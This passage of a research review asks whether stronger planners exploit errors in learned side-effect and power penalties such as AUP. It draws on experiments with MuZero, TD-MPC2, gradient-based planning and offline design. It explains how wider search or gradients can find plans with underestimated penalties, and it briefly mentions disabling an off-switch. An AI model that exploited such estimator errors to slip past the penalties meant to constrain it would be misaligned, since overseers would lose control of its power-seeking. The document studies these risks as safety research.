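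Turner and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty with no learned estimate, which roughly counted how many cells differed from their starting values. With this penalty, the agent caused fewer side effects than with AUP on the second and third tasks, but earned less reward. On the task with random yellow cells, the agent usually earned no reward, and it wandered erratically. A penalty like this has no learned errors to exploit, but it penalizes every change equally, including changes the agent could easily undo.

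None of these scores measures power. An agent could destroy green patterns and end up with fewer options, or gain options without touching a green cell. The SafeLife agents also used a discount factor of 0.97, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. The Q-network's estimates would therefore barely reflect slow ways of gaining power, even if it had learned its auxiliary reward perfectly.

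### When the estimate is harder to learn

Turner and colleagues repeated the easy version of the grey-cell task with different settings, some of which probably changed the Q-network's accuracy. They varied the autoencoder's output from 1 to 64 dimensions and built the auxiliary reward from a random weighting of those dimensions. In most cases, side effects increased with the number of dimensions, which fits their observation that higher-dimensional rewards are harder to learn.

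This is suggestive, but adding dimensions also changes the auxiliary reward, which might then protect the green cells less well even with a perfect Q-network. Turner and colleagues judged learning by how steeply the auxiliary reward rose during training, because its level isn't comparable between runs. They didn't measure the error in the Q-values. A noisy penalty can also fail without the policy exploiting its errors, because it gives the policy poor guidance about which actions to avoid.

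Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training environments, which ranged from 8 to a new one every episode. But for each number of environments, AUP's worst configuration caused fewer side effects than the unpenalized agent. This is encouraging, because an estimator that had only memorized a few environments would probably have done much worse when every episode used a new one.

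Adding more auxiliary reward functions had reduced side effects in the gridworlds without hurting task performance, and the Box level needed about five. In SafeLife, however, one worked well, while four or eight worked poorly. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who suggested that a better understanding of what the Q-networks had learned might explain the result.

This result is a poor test of whether averaging over several auxiliary functions protects against errors. The runs used the default autoencoder with a one-dimensional output, so the additional auxiliary rewards were apparently the same as the first, except perhaps in scale. Copies of one reward add little protection, but that doesn't explain why four auxiliary rewards did worse than one.

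### Exact and learned estimates side by side

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) compares good and bad estimates more directly, using a method closely related to AUP. The method gives agents an extra reward for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. In the version discussed below, an agent gets the full extra reward if it stays as able to do these tasks as it would have been after doing nothing. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for losing the ability to reach states it could otherwise have reached.

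They computed the extra reward exactly where they could and also approximated it with a small neural network. In the two Soko-coin levels, the agent collects two or three coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into positions they can't be moved out of. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode at the end of training.

| Level | No extra reward | Exact | Learned | Share of side effects left with learned estimate |
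|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 22% |
| Soko-coin, two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 27% |
| Soko-coin, three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 | 35% |

The exact method eliminated side effects in every level where it could run, while the learned method left some in every level and a larger share in the most complex ones. Only the learned method was feasible on the largest level, and real environments are far larger. The comparison is imperfect because the exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and the learned agents used 0.95, and the exact agents trained for ten times as many episodes on the two-coin level.

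These results support one premise of the argument about stronger planners, that errors in a learned estimate allow side effects that an exact estimate would prevent. They also support the reply that better estimates would help. Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at finding loopholes in their objectives, but they didn't compare agents of different capability here.

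A more accurate estimate didn't help when the objective was flawed. When the objective didn't include a comparison with doing nothing, agents had an incentive to take the sushi off its conveyor belt, because this kept more future tasks possible. Agents using the exact estimate did so in every episode, while those using the learned estimate did so in 64% of episodes. Adding the comparison reduced these rates to zero and 5%, respectively.

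### Later work

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed AUP and similar penalties. They considered the early results promising for some types of side effects but found that important challenges remained. A search of the literature from 2021 to 2026 turned up no experiment that varied the amount of search, the size of the model or the length of training against a fixed, learned AUP, reachability or empowerment penalty. (Empowerment is a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over what happens next.)

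Some later work penalizes a different kind of power. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to limit how much power their teammates have over them. They define this power as how much a teammate could reduce the agent's return by acting against it for one step. In one of their examples, an agent can choose between an option worth 3, which a hostile teammate could reduce to 0, and one that guarantees 2. With a penalty weight of λ, the first option is worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers the safe option when λ is above one third.

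Li and Dennis tested two training methods in a cooking game, and both reduced teammates' power compared with training on the task alone. One adds a power penalty to the reward. The other has a teammate occasionally act against the agent during training, so the agent experiences the harm of depending on it. With the second method, the agent doesn't need to subtract a separate estimate of power, but it will still learn to tolerate too much power if the hostile teammate misses its most damaging action. *Robust Coordination under Misaligned Communication via Power Regularization* (2024) extends the definition of power to several hostile steps in a row. Both papers concern other agents' power, whereas AUP is meant to limit the agent's own.

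Researchers have also continued to develop estimates of empowerment for purposes other than penalties. *C-STEP* (2026) rewards mobile agents for empowerment to help them navigate safely. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) proposes empowerment as a proxy for the power of language model agents. It proves that, under certain assumptions about how an agent chooses its actions, empowerment is a lower bound on the agent's average reward across many goals. A designer who wanted to penalize power would need an upper bound, because with only a lower bound, an agent with low measured empowerment might still be able to achieve a great deal.

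*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight of an AUP-style penalty according to observed harm. But its gridworld comparison with AUP uses exact Q-values, so there are no estimation errors for a planner to exploit.

The closest match to the missing experiment is *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis by Automatic Detection of Infeasible Plans* (2023), which uses a learned predictor to steer a planner away from plans that an agent couldn't carry out. As the planning budget grew, the version without regularization produced adversarial plans and its performance fell, while versions with regularization consistently did better. The predictor estimates whether a plan is feasible, not how much power it would give the agent, so the result applies to power penalties only by analogy. It does show that more planning can make outcomes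 worse when a learned estimate guides the search, and that changing how the estimate guides the planner can reduce the damage.

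## Does more search make planners exploit errors in learned values?

More search has made some planners worse at their tasks by leading them to actions with inflated value estimates. It has made others much better, even when they relied on a score that often misranks plans. The damage was greatest when the search moved away from the behaviour the value function had learned from. These experiments vary the amount and type of search far more directly than the AUP experiments did, but they don't involve power penalties.

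### How close is the parallel?

A value function estimates the reward an agent will collect from a given state or after a given action. Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner that maximizes this estimate tends to choose overrated plans, just as a penalized planner tends to choose plans whose penalty is underestimated. The estimators are also similar, since AUP computes its penalty from learned Q-functions.

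The parallel is weaker in other ways. AUP's penalty depends on the gap between two Q-values, so if both are too high by the same amount, the penalty doesn't change. If an action would increase the agent's attainable utility, overestimating its Q-value makes the penalty larger, which discourages the action. To evade the penalty, a planner needs an action that looks about as good as doing nothing for the auxiliary reward functions but is actually much better or much worse. The penalty estimate also can't fall below zero, which limits how much it can underestimate the true penalty.

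Another difference is that further training can correct an inflated value, because an agent that acts on it collects less reward than it predicted. Errors in a frozen penalty network may last longer. When the network sets a penalty too low, the agent receives exactly the penalized reward it predicted, so the reward doesn't reveal the mistake. Because these experiments measure only task performance, a search that found more reward and more power would look like a success.

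### MuZero with larger search budgets

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a model of its environment and plans with it using Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows promising actions down a tree of possible futures and adds one new position, and the learned value function estimates the future reward from there. The search budget is the number of simulations.

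Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained MuZero agents with 10 to 50 simulations per move in seven environments. They then tested the agents with up to 625 simulations and no further training, so the estimators stayed fixed while the search grew. More simulations helped in Acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent has to balance, and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They hurt performance in Minipacman, a simplified Ms. Pacman, and made no clear difference in the other four environments. At 625 simulations, the median reward was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the agents' usual number of simulations.

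Hamrick and colleagues repeated the test with the true simulator instead of the learned model, which left the value function and the policy as the main sources of error. Reward now rose with the search budget in every environment except Hero, an Atari game. The median gain was only about 2 percentage points, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled. Part of the Ms. Pacman gain may be unrealistic, because the simulator contains information the agent can't normally see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

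Hamrick and colleagues also tested Minipacman agents on mazes they had not trained on. With the learned model, reward improved very slightly up to 125 simulations and then dropped sharply. With the simulator, reward began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Removing the model's errors therefore allowed roughly 25 times as much search before performance suffered. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the decline with the simulator to errors in the value function and the policy.

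The type of search mattered much more than the budget. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, performance collapsed with any amount of search, even with the simulator. Sokoban has five possible actions, so a five-step search tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This was already far worse than following the learned policy without search. The breadth-first planner ignored the policy and passed the highest value it found back up the tree, whereas MuZero passes back an average. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value function has larger errors for actions the policy seldom takes, so a planner that tries every action runs into those errors immediately.

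Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, found direct evidence for this explanation in Atari games. They took strong pre-trained agents and searched every action sequence up to a fixed depth, using an exact emulator. Scores fell in various games, sometimes to the level of random play. In one Breakout example, the ball was dropping and the agent should have moved left. The position after moving left was familiar, and the value function rated it lowest because the agent was about to lose. It overestimated the less familiar positions, so the search moved right.

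A modest difference in accuracy caused this failure. The average Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent a value estimate is with the rewards and values that follow it, was 1.5 times lower for the agent's usual actions than for other actions in Breakout, and 2 times lower in Frostbite. Yet a one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of states in Breakout and 2% in Frostbite. Hallak and colleagues then subtracted the extra overestimation they expected in the less familiar branches. With this correction, scores rose as the search got deeper, and in several games they more than doubled. The value function was therefore good enough to support search once the planner corrected for its uneven accuracy.

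### How a policy prior protects the search

MuZero's tree search uses its learned policy as a prior, meaning a starting guess about which actions deserve attention. At each position, it follows the action with the highest value of:

Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the action's current value estimate, π(a) is the probability the policy gives it, n(a) is how many times the search has tried it, N is the total tries at that position, and c is close to constant. The second term is a bonus for exploring. An action with a probability of 0.01 gets one-fiftieth of the bonus of an equally explored action with a probability of 0.5, so the search will seldom try it unless its estimated value is clearly higher.

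*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied MuZero agents in two control tasks and Breakout. It found that the learned model predicts value less accurately for policies further from the one that collected its training data, and that the policy prior steers the search towards actions where the model is more accurate. This keeps the search close to behaviour that is well covered by the data.

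The protection fades as the search grows. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that the share of visits each action receives is close to the solution of a simpler problem, which is to choose a policy y that maximizes:

Σₐ Q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(π, y)

The KL divergence penalizes y for departing from the prior π, and its weight λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations. With a hundred times as many simulations, the penalty is about ten times weaker.

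Suppose the usual action has a prior probability of 0.99 and a value of 0.5. An unfamiliar action has a prior probability of 0.01 and a true value of 0.2, but its estimated value is 0.6. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) writes the weight as C/√N, and 1.25 is a typical value of C for MuZero. The solution then gives the bad action a probability of about 2% after 25 simulations, 4% after 100, 51% after 625 and 88% after 10,000. These figures assume that the estimate stays at 0.6. In practice, a larger search also looks further past the bad action and may find that it leads to poor outcomes.

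A prior would protect a penalized planner only if the penalty network had been trained on behaviour similar to what the prior favours. This wasn't the case in SafeLife, where the network's data for the auxiliary reward came from random exploration. A prior that favoured competent play might have kept a planner away from the random-looking behaviour that made up most of that data.

### Adding search to MR.Q and TD-MPC2

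Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, two similar methods for controlling simulated bodies. Both learn a model of the environment, a value function and a policy network. TD-MPC2 searches with its model before each action, while MR.Q uses its model only to learn a useful representation of the environment. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2. The search samples 512 three-step action sequences in each of six rounds, bases each new round on the best 64 from the previous one, and uses the value function to estimate future reward after the third step.

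Adding search lowered MR.Q's performance in 16 of 17 tasks, but TD-MPC2 did better with search in 12 of them. The table shows seven of the 17 tasks. The first four have a maximum score of 1,000. The prediction error is the average gap between the value the search predicts and the value the agent obtains.

| Task | Effect of search on MR.Q | Effect of search on TD-MPC2 | MR.Q prediction error | TD-MPC2 prediction error |
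|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid-stand | −757 | +234 | 4 | 41 |
| Humanoid-walk | −291 | +273 | 15 | 41 |
| Walker-run | −263 | +158 | 13 | 12 |
| Dog-stand | −238 | −349 | 16 | 4 |
| HalfCheetah | −8,395 | +6,502 | 208 | 60 |
| Walker2d | −5,870 | −1,963 | 37 | 44 |
| Ant | +166 | −1,901 | 137 | 539 |

Some of these losses are nearly total. In Walker2d, MR.Q scored 6,039 without search and 169 with it. Average prediction accuracy doesn't explain when search hurts, since TD-MPC2's predictions in humanoid-stand had ten times the error of MR.Q's and search still helped TD-MPC2.

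The direction of the errors better matches where search helped or hurt. Adding search to MR.Q made its value function overestimate in nearly every environment that Chang and colleagues checked, and search helped only in Ant, where the overestimation was smallest. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation was high in the five tasks where search hurt its performance.

The search helps cause these errors as well as exploiting them. The agent collects data by taking the actions the search picks, but the value function's training target depends on what the policy network would do next. If the two choose different actions, the data rarely contains the outcomes of the policy network's choices, so inflated value estimates for those choices go uncorrected. The experiment therefore tests search during learning, unlike Hamrick and colleagues' tests with fixed estimators. It also compares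 one amount of search with none, so it doesn't show whether a larger search would have done more damage.

### Taking the lowest of several estimates

Chang and colleagues' remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both in training and during the search. The ten estimates tend to be close together for familiar actions and far apart for unfamiliar ones. Suppose they are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for a familiar action and 10 for an unfamiliar one. The lowest of the ten will then be about 1.5 below the average for the familiar action and 15 below it for the unfamiliar one. The planner will therefore choose an unfamiliar action only if its average estimate is much higher than a familiar one's.

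The table gives average scores, which are scaled differently for the Gym tasks. HumanoidBench is a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, and the version with hands is harder to control.

| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
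| HumanoidBench with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q also includes some smaller changes, but the number of value functions clearly matters. Using two instead of ten lowered the score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands, while using twenty made little difference. When the search used the average of the ten estimates and training still used the lowest, the score on HumanoidBench with hands fell by 0.19, so using the lowest estimate seems to matter during planning as well as training. The remedy wasn't enough on the Control Suite, where MRS.Q still did slightly worse than MR.Q without search.

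For a power penalty, the equivalent would be to train several estimators and use the highest penalty among them. This would help with plans on which the estimators disagree, but it would also discourage harmless, unusual plans. It would not help if all the estimators wrongly gave a power-gaining plan a penalty near zero.

### Wider searches that succeed with a flawed score

In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) found that searching more widely with an unreliable score brought large gains. They studied two planners that receive a picture of a goal and look for actions that lead to it. A neural network turns images into lists of numbers, and a learned model predicts how those numbers will change. Each plan's score is the distance between the predicted result and the goal. The small search compared 320 action sequences over five rounds, and the large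 one compared 9,000 over thirty rounds. Each round sampled near the previous round's best.

The results below are for JEPA-WM, one of the two planners, when it carried out a single plan without replanning. The other planner showed a similar pattern. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The other two tasks involve navigation.

| Task | Success, small search | Success, large search | A final candidate would succeed, small search | A final candidate would succeed, large search |
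|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 12.5% | 67.4% | 26.4% | 68.8% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 73.6% | 36.1% | 84.0% |
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 77.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |

Zhang and Li ran the candidates from the last round of each search to see which ones would have worked. After the small search on PointMaze, 90.3% of episodes had at least one candidate that would have succeeded, but the best-scoring candidate succeeded in only 56.2%. After the large search, the best-scoring candidate did about as well as a random one from the same round. On Push-T, both succeeded 66.7% of the time.

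The score was evidently good enough to guide the search towards promising plans, but too coarse to choose between them at the end. This resembles the case of normally distributed errors, in which the proxy score gets worse at ranking the top plans while their true quality keeps rising. The result is good evidence that widening a search doesn't always lead to worse plans when the score is imperfect.

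The results are weaker evidence of how far the planners exploited the score, because Zhang and Li measured success rather than the gap between predicted and actual distance. The plans may have become more overrated even as they improved. The score is also a distance to a goal rather than a learned value. It failed worst in a MetaWorld task where a robot arm has to reach a point beyond a wall, and Zhang and Li didn't run the large search on that task. When the score was used to rank recorded action sequences, the one it ranked first did worse than one picked at random. In 26% of episodes, at least one sequence succeeded, but the score never ranked a successful one first.

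Zhang and Li also trained two new scorers that ranked a fixed set of candidates better than the original score did, but neither raised the success rate. Accuracy on a fixed set of plans may therefore be a poor guide to how well an estimator performs when a planner searches with it.

*V-VLAPS* (2026) reports that more search helped a planner with a learned value function in simulated robot tasks. Tripling the search time limit from 600 to 1,800 seconds raised its success rate from 87.4% to 91.6%. Without the value function, the same planner improved only from 87.4% to 88.4%. The tests used 100 episodes in each of five sets of tasks, so the difference between the planners is suggestive but not conclusive.

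Search also helps in board games. Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero agents won 72% of their 9×9 Go games against a program that plays at the level of a strong amateur, while agents that searched only during training won 40%. They note that the original MuZero experiments also found that more search improved play in Go. One likely reason is that MuZero trains on games in which it uses search to choose its moves. When search overrates a move, MuZero tends to lose, and the loss can correct the value function.

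### What separates the cases

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, propose that the effect of more search depends on how noisy the candidates' scores are. They tested beam search, in which a language model builds an answer step by step. With a beam width of k, the search extends each of k partial answers in k ways and keeps the k candidates with the highest scores. The scores came from either a model trained to judge each reasoning step or the language model's own confidence in its text. With the trained judge, widening the beam from 1 to 4 raised accuracy for all three language models, by 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points. With the confidence score, one model's accuracy hardly changed and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points.

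They derive a limit on how many candidates the search can usefully compare:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

Δ is the difference in quality between a correct candidate and an incorrect one, and σ is the standard deviation of the score's error. The limit is between 2 and 3 candidates if Δ equals σ, 16 if Δ is 2.33 times σ, and about 3,000 if Δ is 4 times σ. If this is right, a moderately more accurate estimator could allow a much wider search.

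However, noise of this kind shouldn't make a search worse than no search. In Dalal and colleagues' model, every candidate's score is equally noisy, so the correct candidate is the most likely to score highest, and picking the highest score can't be worse than picking at random, however noisy the scores are. The losses with the confidence score may be partly chance, since the largest is only about one and a half standard errors. If they are real, the score is probably too high for some kinds of wrong answer.

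Search does harm only if the errors favour bad plans. This can happen without any general bias if the estimates are noisier for unfamiliar plans and those plans are usually worse, as Hallak and colleagues found in Atari. Breadth-first search probably failed in MuZero for the same reason. Priors and pessimistic estimates help because they make the search less likely to choose an unfamiliar plan whose value is overestimated.

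The effect of more search also depends on how well the planner does to begin with. The Atari agents and MR.Q already had good policies, so search had more room to make them worse than to improve them. The small search on Push-T failed seven times out of eight, which left many good plans for a larger search to find. In the beam search experiments, the trained judge helped the weakest language model most.

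More search can lower performance for reasons other than exploitation. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow*, Moerland, Deichler and colleagues (2020) trained agents with a perfect model and a fixed amount of computing time. The agents did best with 8 or 32 simulations per move, depending on the task. Larger searches left them less time to learn. In a driving task, an agent completed 750 episodes with 16 simulations per move but 93 with 128. Chang and colleagues show that a search can also do badly because it rarely samples a good plan, even with a perfect value function.

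A wider search could easily lead a planner with a learned power penalty to exploit errors in its power estimates, because plans that gain a lot of power are likely to be rare in the estimator's training data. A wider search would be safer if the estimator had been trained on many such plans, or if the planner treated unfamiliar plans as dangerous until it had better evidence.

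## Do gradient-based optimization and longer horizons make exploitation worse?

Gradients can lead a planner to errors that random sampling would almost never find. In one set of experiments, a gradient-based planner exploited a learned model, while a sampling-based planner using the same model did not. Elsewhere, gradients have improved real performance. Longer horizons make a planner more likely to overfit to an inaccurate model, and they let small errors build up. Longer horizons also make any particular loophole harder to find, unless the planner has more computing power or guidance.

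### Following the slope of the penalized score

The searches described so far only need the score of each plan. A gradient-based planner also uses the slope, which is how much the score would change if each number in the plan changed slightly. The planner starts with a possibly random plan and runs it through a learned model of the environment to predict the resulting states. It adds up the predicted task rewards and subtracts the estimated penalties to get the score. Then it works backwards through this calculation to find the slope for every number in every action, moves all the numbers a small step in the directions that raise the score, and repeats. This requires actions that vary continuously, such as the force of a motor, or a continuous approximation of discrete ones.

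For AUP with one auxiliary reward function, the slope of the penalty for an action a in a given state is:

λ · sign(Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)) · ∂Q(s, a)/∂a

If the action's learned Q-value is higher than that of doing nothing, the planner can reduce the penalty by changing the action to lower its Q-value. The new action might give the agent less power, or its learned Q-value might just be too low. The slope doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it measures only how fast the learned Q-value falls. Once the two Q-values match, lowering the action's Q-value further doesn't reduce the penalty.

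The SafeLife experiments didn't test this kind of planner. Their policy also learned by gradient steps, but from the rewards of actions it had tried, without differentiating through the penalty network.

### Many small changes that add up

Suppose an estimator has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of an image, and its error is a weighted sum of them. Each weight is 0.01 or −0.01, so changing one input by 0.01 changes the error by 0.0001. If a planner moves every input up or down by 0.01 at random, most of these effects cancel, and the error typically changes by about 0.01. The best of a million random attempts would raise it by about 0.05.

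The gradient gives the sign of every weight, so a gradient-based planner can move each input in the direction that increases the error. The effects add up to 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, although no input moves by more than 0.01. A random attempt has less than a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of achieving even half of this total.

The advantage of gradient-based optimization over random search grows with the number of inputs. With d inputs, a gradient-based change shifts the estimate √d times as much as a typical random change. With 16 inputs, that is a factor of 4, and one random attempt in 65,536 moves every input in the right direction, so a wide random search would find the same error.

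A plan can improve even as its error grows. If the true score is also a weighted sum of the same inputs, with weights unrelated to the error's, following the gradient of the proxy score raises both the true score and the error. They grow in the same proportions as in the earlier model with normally distributed errors, so the gradient-based planner acts like a sampling planner with a very large number of samples. Following the gradient does harm if the true score stops rising while the proxy score continues to rise, or if the gradient comes mostly from the error.

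An estimator's slope can be wrong even when its values are accurate. For example, an error of 0.001 · sin(1000x) is never larger than 0.001, but its slope can be as steep as 1. Standard training makes the values accurate but does little to correct the slopes. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) cites a theoretical bound on how badly a search can do, which tightens as the learned slopes get closer to the true ones.

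### Gradients and sampling with the same world model

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types of planner. Both used the same world model (a learned model of the environment) and looked for actions whose predicted result was close to a goal image, as in Zhang and Li's experiments. Each planned five actions, carried out the first and planned again.

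The sampling planner used the cross-entropy method (CEM). In each of 30 rounds, it drew 300 action sequences and fitted a normal distribution to the best 30, then sampled the next round's sequences from that distribution. The gradient-based planner took 100 gradient steps from a random starting plan. In PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a target in a maze, the gradient-based planner reduced the predicted distance to the target but not the actual distance. With CEM, the predicted and actual distances were almost the same.

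The table shows how often each planner succeeded over 50 episodes. The last two columns show the gradient-based planner after two attempts to improve the world model.

| Task | CEM | Gradients | Gradients, after training on the planner's own actions | Gradients, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 92% | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 92% | 68% | 88% | 98% |
| Wall | 82% | 80% | 80% | 96% |
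| Reacher | 66% | 42% | Not tested | 76% |

CEM also used more than ten times as much computing time, so the gradient-based planner may have failed partly because it searched less. However, the predicted distance fell while the actual distance didn't, which we would expect from exploitation but not from too little search.

Agrawal and colleagues first tried running the gradient-based planner's chosen actions in a simulator and retraining the world model on the outcomes, but this didn't close the gap between predicted and actual distance. They then looked for small changes to each training example that would most increase the model's prediction error, using the same sign-based step as in the example with 10,000 inputs. Training on these altered examples smoothed the score's slopes and narrowed the gap.

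They conclude that more data and computing power alone won't make gradient-based planning work. That seems too strong, since they made only one training pass over at most 6,000 extra trajectories, and success in PointMaze still rose from 68% to 88%. But the results suggest that an estimator needs a different kind of training to withstand a planner that uses gradients.

### Cases where gradients help

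In *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026) found much less sign of exploitation. They used 52 trained TD-MPC2 agents across 32 tasks and kept the learned models and value functions fixed. In each of four rounds, their planner sampled 192 three-step plans, copied the best eight and improved each copy with two gradient steps. They compared it with a planner that used the same budget for extra samples instead, counting each gradient as three plan evaluations.

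With the initial settings, gradients improved the predicted score of the chosen plan for 51 of the 52 agents. For the ten agents with the largest predicted improvements, the actual score rose by an average of 67.8 points, on tasks with a maximum of about 1,000. For the other 42, it rose by 0.2 points. If the gradients had mainly exploited errors, the agents with the largest predicted improvements should have shown little improvement in actual score.

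There are reasons to be cautious, though. Nine of the ten agents controlled a simulated humanoid or dog, and in an earlier test on 24 new agents, predicted improvement had failed to rank the real gains. Cai and colleagues also chose the gradient step size separately for each agent, using trial episodes in the real environment, which would have ruled out settings that badly exploited the model. Designers of a power penalty could do the same only if they could measure the true penalty.

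The two experiments also used gradients differently. Cai and colleagues made two short adjustments to plans that already looked good, whereas Agrawal and colleagues took a hundred steps from a random start. The risk of exploitation may therefore depend more on how far the gradients move a plan than on whether the planner uses them.

Sampling planners can also drift towards errors, because each round samples near the plans ranked highest in the previous one. Cai and colleagues tested this in two simulated walking and running tasks, using a different learned model. In the first round, they replaced the plans the model ranked highest with the plans that were actually best, then let the model do all the later ranking. The final plan performed better in all 12 runs, so the model's first-round errors had evidently misdirected the rest of the search.

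### Designing against a learned score

Engineers face a similar problem when they have test results for a fixed set of designs and can't test new ones during the search for a better one. According to the review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2025), a common approach is to train a network to predict the results and then use gradients to find a design with a high predicted score. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues warn in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) that it is easy to find designs that "fool" such a network.

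Their results are more mixed than this. The table compares gradient ascent with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples designs and moves towards the best ones. It shows true scores, averaged over eight trials.

| Task | Best design in the data | Gradient ascent | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.054 |
| DNA that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.953 |
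| DNA that increases protein production | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.707 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.465 |
| Ant robot's body | 0.565 | 0.293 | 1.214 |
| D'Kitty robot's body | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.724 |
| Hopper robot's controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.604 |

Gradient ascent beat CMA-ES in five of the seven tasks. It did worse than the best existing design in two tasks, and CMA-ES did so in three, so sampling was not clearly safer. However, an agent usually carries out only one plan, whereas Trabucco and colleagues tested 128 designs from each method and reported the best, which hides any failures among the other 127.

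*Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar surprise. In its analysis, gradient ascent performed well, although theory predicted that it would produce designs that exploit the network. The paper suggests that the structure of the DNA data may be the cause.

Trabucco and colleagues propose training the network to give conservative predictions for designs that gradient ascent finds. During training, they run 50 gradient steps from existing designs, then lower the predictions for the resulting designs and raise them for the existing ones. This gave an average normalized score of 0.985 across the tasks, compared with 0.750 for ordinary gradient ascent. A power penalty could be trained similarly, by raising the estimated penalty for plans that a gradient-based planner finds. But this correction is only reliable within the range searched during training,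 and a planner that takes many more steps could move beyond that range.

Some failures don't depend on gradients. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a proof about a class of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. A learner can predict these functions accurately on average from a moderate number of samples, and the minimum is easy to find if the functions can be queried freely. But no method that sees only a moderate number of samples can guarantee a value much less than 0.5 above the minimum, because the samples contain almost no information about the details that determine where the minimum is.

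Qian and colleagues also prove that, for bowl-shaped functions, gradient descent works well if the learned slopes are accurate at the points it visits, even if they are wrong elsewhere. However, this guarantee applies to a particular optimizer. A stronger planner may visit different points, where the estimator may not be accurate enough even if it was for a weaker planner.

### What gradients can't reach

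A gradient gives only the direction in which the score rises from the current plan. If a planner following it would have to pass through lower-scoring plans to reach an exploitable error, it will probably stop at a nearer peak. Agrawal and colleagues found many such peaks and dips in the score before adversarial training, and suggest they explain part of the gradient-based planner's poor performance. A smoother score could therefore make any large remaining error easier to reach.

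Gradients are also unreliable when a small change in an action has an abrupt effect. For instance, a slight change may determine whether a robot's foot catches on a stair or clears it, and the gradient on one side of that boundary is a poor guide to what happens on the other. Large gradient steps can also make plans worse. In the humanoid running task, Cai and colleagues found that increasing the step size from 0.02 to 0.05 turned an average predicted improvement of 0.398 into a predicted loss of 0.128. A gradient-based planner can thus produce bad plans by overshooting, without exploiting errors in the learned estimates.

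Physical dynamics impose another limit. In the example with 10,000 inputs, the planner could change each input separately, but a real agent chooses actions, and physics determines how those actions change its sensor inputs. Suppose the planner controls only ten numbers, each of which shifts all 10,000 inputs in its own random pattern. A change of the same overall size can then add at most about 0.03 to the error, instead of 1. This is only about three times what a typical random change adds, so sampling would find errors nearly as large.

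This may be why gradients are riskier in design problems, where the optimizer can often set each input directly. A learned world model weakens the protection, because the planner is then constrained only by the model's version of physics. It might choose actions that lead to an impossible predicted state with a low estimated penalty. The real outcome would be different, and an agent that replans after every action might correct course, though perhaps not if the first action disabled an off-switch.

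### Longer horizons and overfitting

With A possible actions at each step, there are Aʰ plans of h steps. Five actions give 125 plans at three steps and about two million at nine, as in the gridworlds, though many of these lead to the same states. If one plan in a million falls into a blind spot, a planner that checks every plan has roughly a 0.01% chance of finding such a plan at three steps and an 86% chance at nine.

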